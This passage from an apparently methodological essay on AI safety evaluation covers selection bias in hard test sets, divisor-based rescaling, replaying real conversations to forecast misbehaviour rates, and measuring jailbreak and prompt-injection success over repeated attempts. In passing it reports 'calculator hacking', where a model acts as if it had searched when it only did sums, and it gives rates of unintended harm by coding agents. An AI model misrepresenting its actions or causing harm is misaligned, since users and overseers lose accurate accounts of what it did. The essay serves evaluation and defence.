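The formula divides by the chance of selection, so it cannot estimate the failure rate among conversations that had no chance of being selected. Most hard sets have this problem because the curator discards every prompt that the filter model handled well.

On a fresh run over the earlier pool of 10,000 prompts, the filter model should fail about 46 times on the 240 prompts the curator kept and about 194 times on the 9,760 the curator threw away. About four-fifths of its failures would therefore be outside the hard set. Someone who knew only the hard-set result and the size of the pool could say that the failure rate across the pool was at least 0.46%, but not that it was 2.4%.

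OpenAI used a similar cut-off in one of its tests for GPT-4.5. For each category, it took the 200 public WildChat conversations whose last user message scored highest on its moderation classifier. This is a sensible way to find toxic conversations, but it excludes every conversation ranked below the top 200, including any dangerous request phrased politely enough to score low. No weighting of the 200 can recover the failure rate on the excluded conversations.

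The chances of selection can also be above zero but unrecorded. Suppose a hard set includes 200 failures that users reported. Those 200 represent 2,000 failures if users report one in ten, or 20,000 if they report one in a hundred. Without a record of how often users report failures, the evaluator has no basis for choosing between these figures. Prompts that people wrote for a test are an even bigger problem, because they weren't drawn from real conversations and so have no chance of selection to record.

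A curator can prevent the first of these problems with little extra work by keeping a random sample of the rejected prompts. Every prompt then has some chance of being checked, even if it is only 1%.

### Dividing a hard-set score by ten

Another approach is to measure how much harder the set is than ordinary traffic and divide the set's failure rate by that factor. OpenAI does this with its first-person fairness test, which it used on GPT-5.5 Instant and included in the GPT-5.6 system card. A simulated user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o compares the answers for typically male and female names and rates any harmful stereotypes in the differences.

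OpenAI chose the prompts to be ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. After the division, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.0072, and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.0093. Dividing all three scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so the divisor matters only to someone who reads 0.0101 as an estimate of bias in ordinary use.

Dividing the failure rate on a hard set by a fixed number gives the right rate in ordinary use for every model only if the ratio between the two rates is the same for every model. Suppose hard prompts make up 5% of traffic, and an old model fails on 20% of them and about 1.05% of the rest. Its rate in use is 2%, so the right divisor is ten. If a new model halves both failure rates, it fails on 10% of the hard set and 1% of traffic, and dividing by ten still works. If another new model halves the failure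 rate only on hard prompts, it also fails on 10% of the hard set, but its rate in use is 1.5%, and dividing by ten would underestimate it as 1%.

The factor of ten may also not hold for newer models, because OpenAI picked the prompts for GPT-4o-mini's poor performance on them. In the earlier example of two equally safe models with unrelated failures, the outsider scored 2.4% on both the hard set and the pool. Dividing its hard-set score by eight, the right factor for the filter model, would give 0.3%, which is far too low. The same mistake could make recent models look less biased than they are. OpenAI doesn't report checking the divisor against ordinary traffic for the three models it compared.

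Williams and colleagues provide enough data to calculate the actual divisors for harmful content. Each divisor in the table is a model's rate of unsafe answers on the difficult production prompts divided by its measured rate in ChatGPT.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 370 | 690 | 580 | 0 |
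| Sexual content | 78 | 125 | 44 | 61 |

The divisor for violence is fairly stable, and its variation could easily be due to chance. The divisor for hate fell almost ninefold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. An evaluator using the GPT-5 divisor would have predicted about two hateful replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.2, but the actual figure was 17.8. The zero means that GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. It still had 11.4 per 100,000 in use, which can't be estimated by dividing a hard-set rate of zero.

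Some of these swings are probably noise, since a score of 2.1% can come from a few failures. Williams and colleagues also tried a more flexible conversion, fitting a separate curve for each category to the three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 12.1 violent replies per 100,000, close to the actual 13.7, but it predicted 18.6 hateful replies per 100,000 when the actual rate was 39.0. It predicted 0.7 per 100,000 for non-violent wrongdoing.

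### Replaying real conversations

A more direct method is to sample ordinary conversations and grade them. OpenAI did this for GPT-5's sycophancy, but only after the model's release. To get an estimate before release, Williams and colleagues take a random set of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some refined from a list that OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. The share of replies with each problem is used as the forecast, without dividing it by anything.

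They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts for individual categories were within a factor of two to five of the rate later measured in use. The replay was also better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among 13 cases of harmful content where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the six cases the hard prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the hard prompts.

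The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the outcomes, though after the model's release. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The replay did better than that assumption mainly in categories where the rate had changed a lot. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

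Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a test setup.

Although the sample was random, it excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates don't cover them. Failure rates from ordinary use should also be reported with the date they were measured, because they can change over time. In the typical category, they varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that variation.

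Outside researchers can't sample private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations that are two or three years old. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is quite good for a researcher who would otherwise have no estimate.

OpenAI now reports estimates from representative traffic alongside the hard prompts, as it did for GPT-5.5. It has extended the replay to coding agents, which is harder because the agent's commands need realistic results. On the staff coding tasks described earlier, OpenAI flagged severe misbehaviour in 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, about half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. In an adversarial set of office tasks, Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for Sol, a reduction of more than four-fifths. The tests cover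 different behaviour, so the reductions needn't match, but the larger one would have been too optimistic as a forecast for coding work. OpenAI warns that even the replayed tasks are a better guide to how the models behave inside the company than outside it.

Replaying conversations works poorly for very rare failures. A sample of one million will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and then correct for this with the weighting described above.

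### Resistance to attack

Weighting by ordinary use is the wrong way to measure how well a model resists a determined attacker. Suppose a jailbreak appears in one conversation in ten million and always works. It adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the failure rate in ordinary use, so it would barely change a weighted score. But an attacker who learns the jailbreak can use it as often as they like.

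The chance of a successful attack depends on the best attack available and the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

OpenAI reports a result of this kind for prompt injection, using 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates should not be scaled down to account for the rarity of such attacks in ordinary traffic.

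The grader's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly calls 1% of safe responses harmful, a model that never fails still has about a 39% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 50 attempts. OpenAI points out that a high attacker budget tests the grader as well as the model.

### What to report with a hard set

A curator can publish enough information for others to interpret a hard set's scores, even though the set can't be made representative. The table lists what a report should state, with example entries for a set built from the pool of 10,000 prompts.

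| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 10,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from English conversations in March 2026, without business customers or attached files |
| Selection rule | Every request that received an unsafe answer in a single run at temperature 1 |
| Filter models and dates | Model A, the version released on March 3, tested on April 10 |
| Share kept | 240 of 10,000 (2.4%) |
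| Fresh-run score | Model A fails on 19% of the kept requests, averaged over five new runs |
| Label audit | Two reviewers checked 200 kept and 200 rejected requests, and found 18 and 2 wrong labels |
| Random comparison sample | Model A fails on 20 of 1,000 rejected requests (2.0%) |

The estimate requires a comparison sample, which is the part curators most often leave out. Model A's failure rate on the whole pool is 2.4% × 19% + 97.6% × 2.0%, or about 2.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Anyone can estimate a new model's rate the same way by running the model on the hard set and the same 1,000 rejected requests.

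The label audit can change what a score means. On the production prompts about hate, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate disallowed content had caused the low score, and its policies allow such translations.

Describing the pool matters just as much, because the 2.4% failure rate applies to harmful requests, not to all conversations. If one conversation in 200 contains a harmful request like those in the pool, the failure rate across all conversations is about 0.012%, or one in 8,300.
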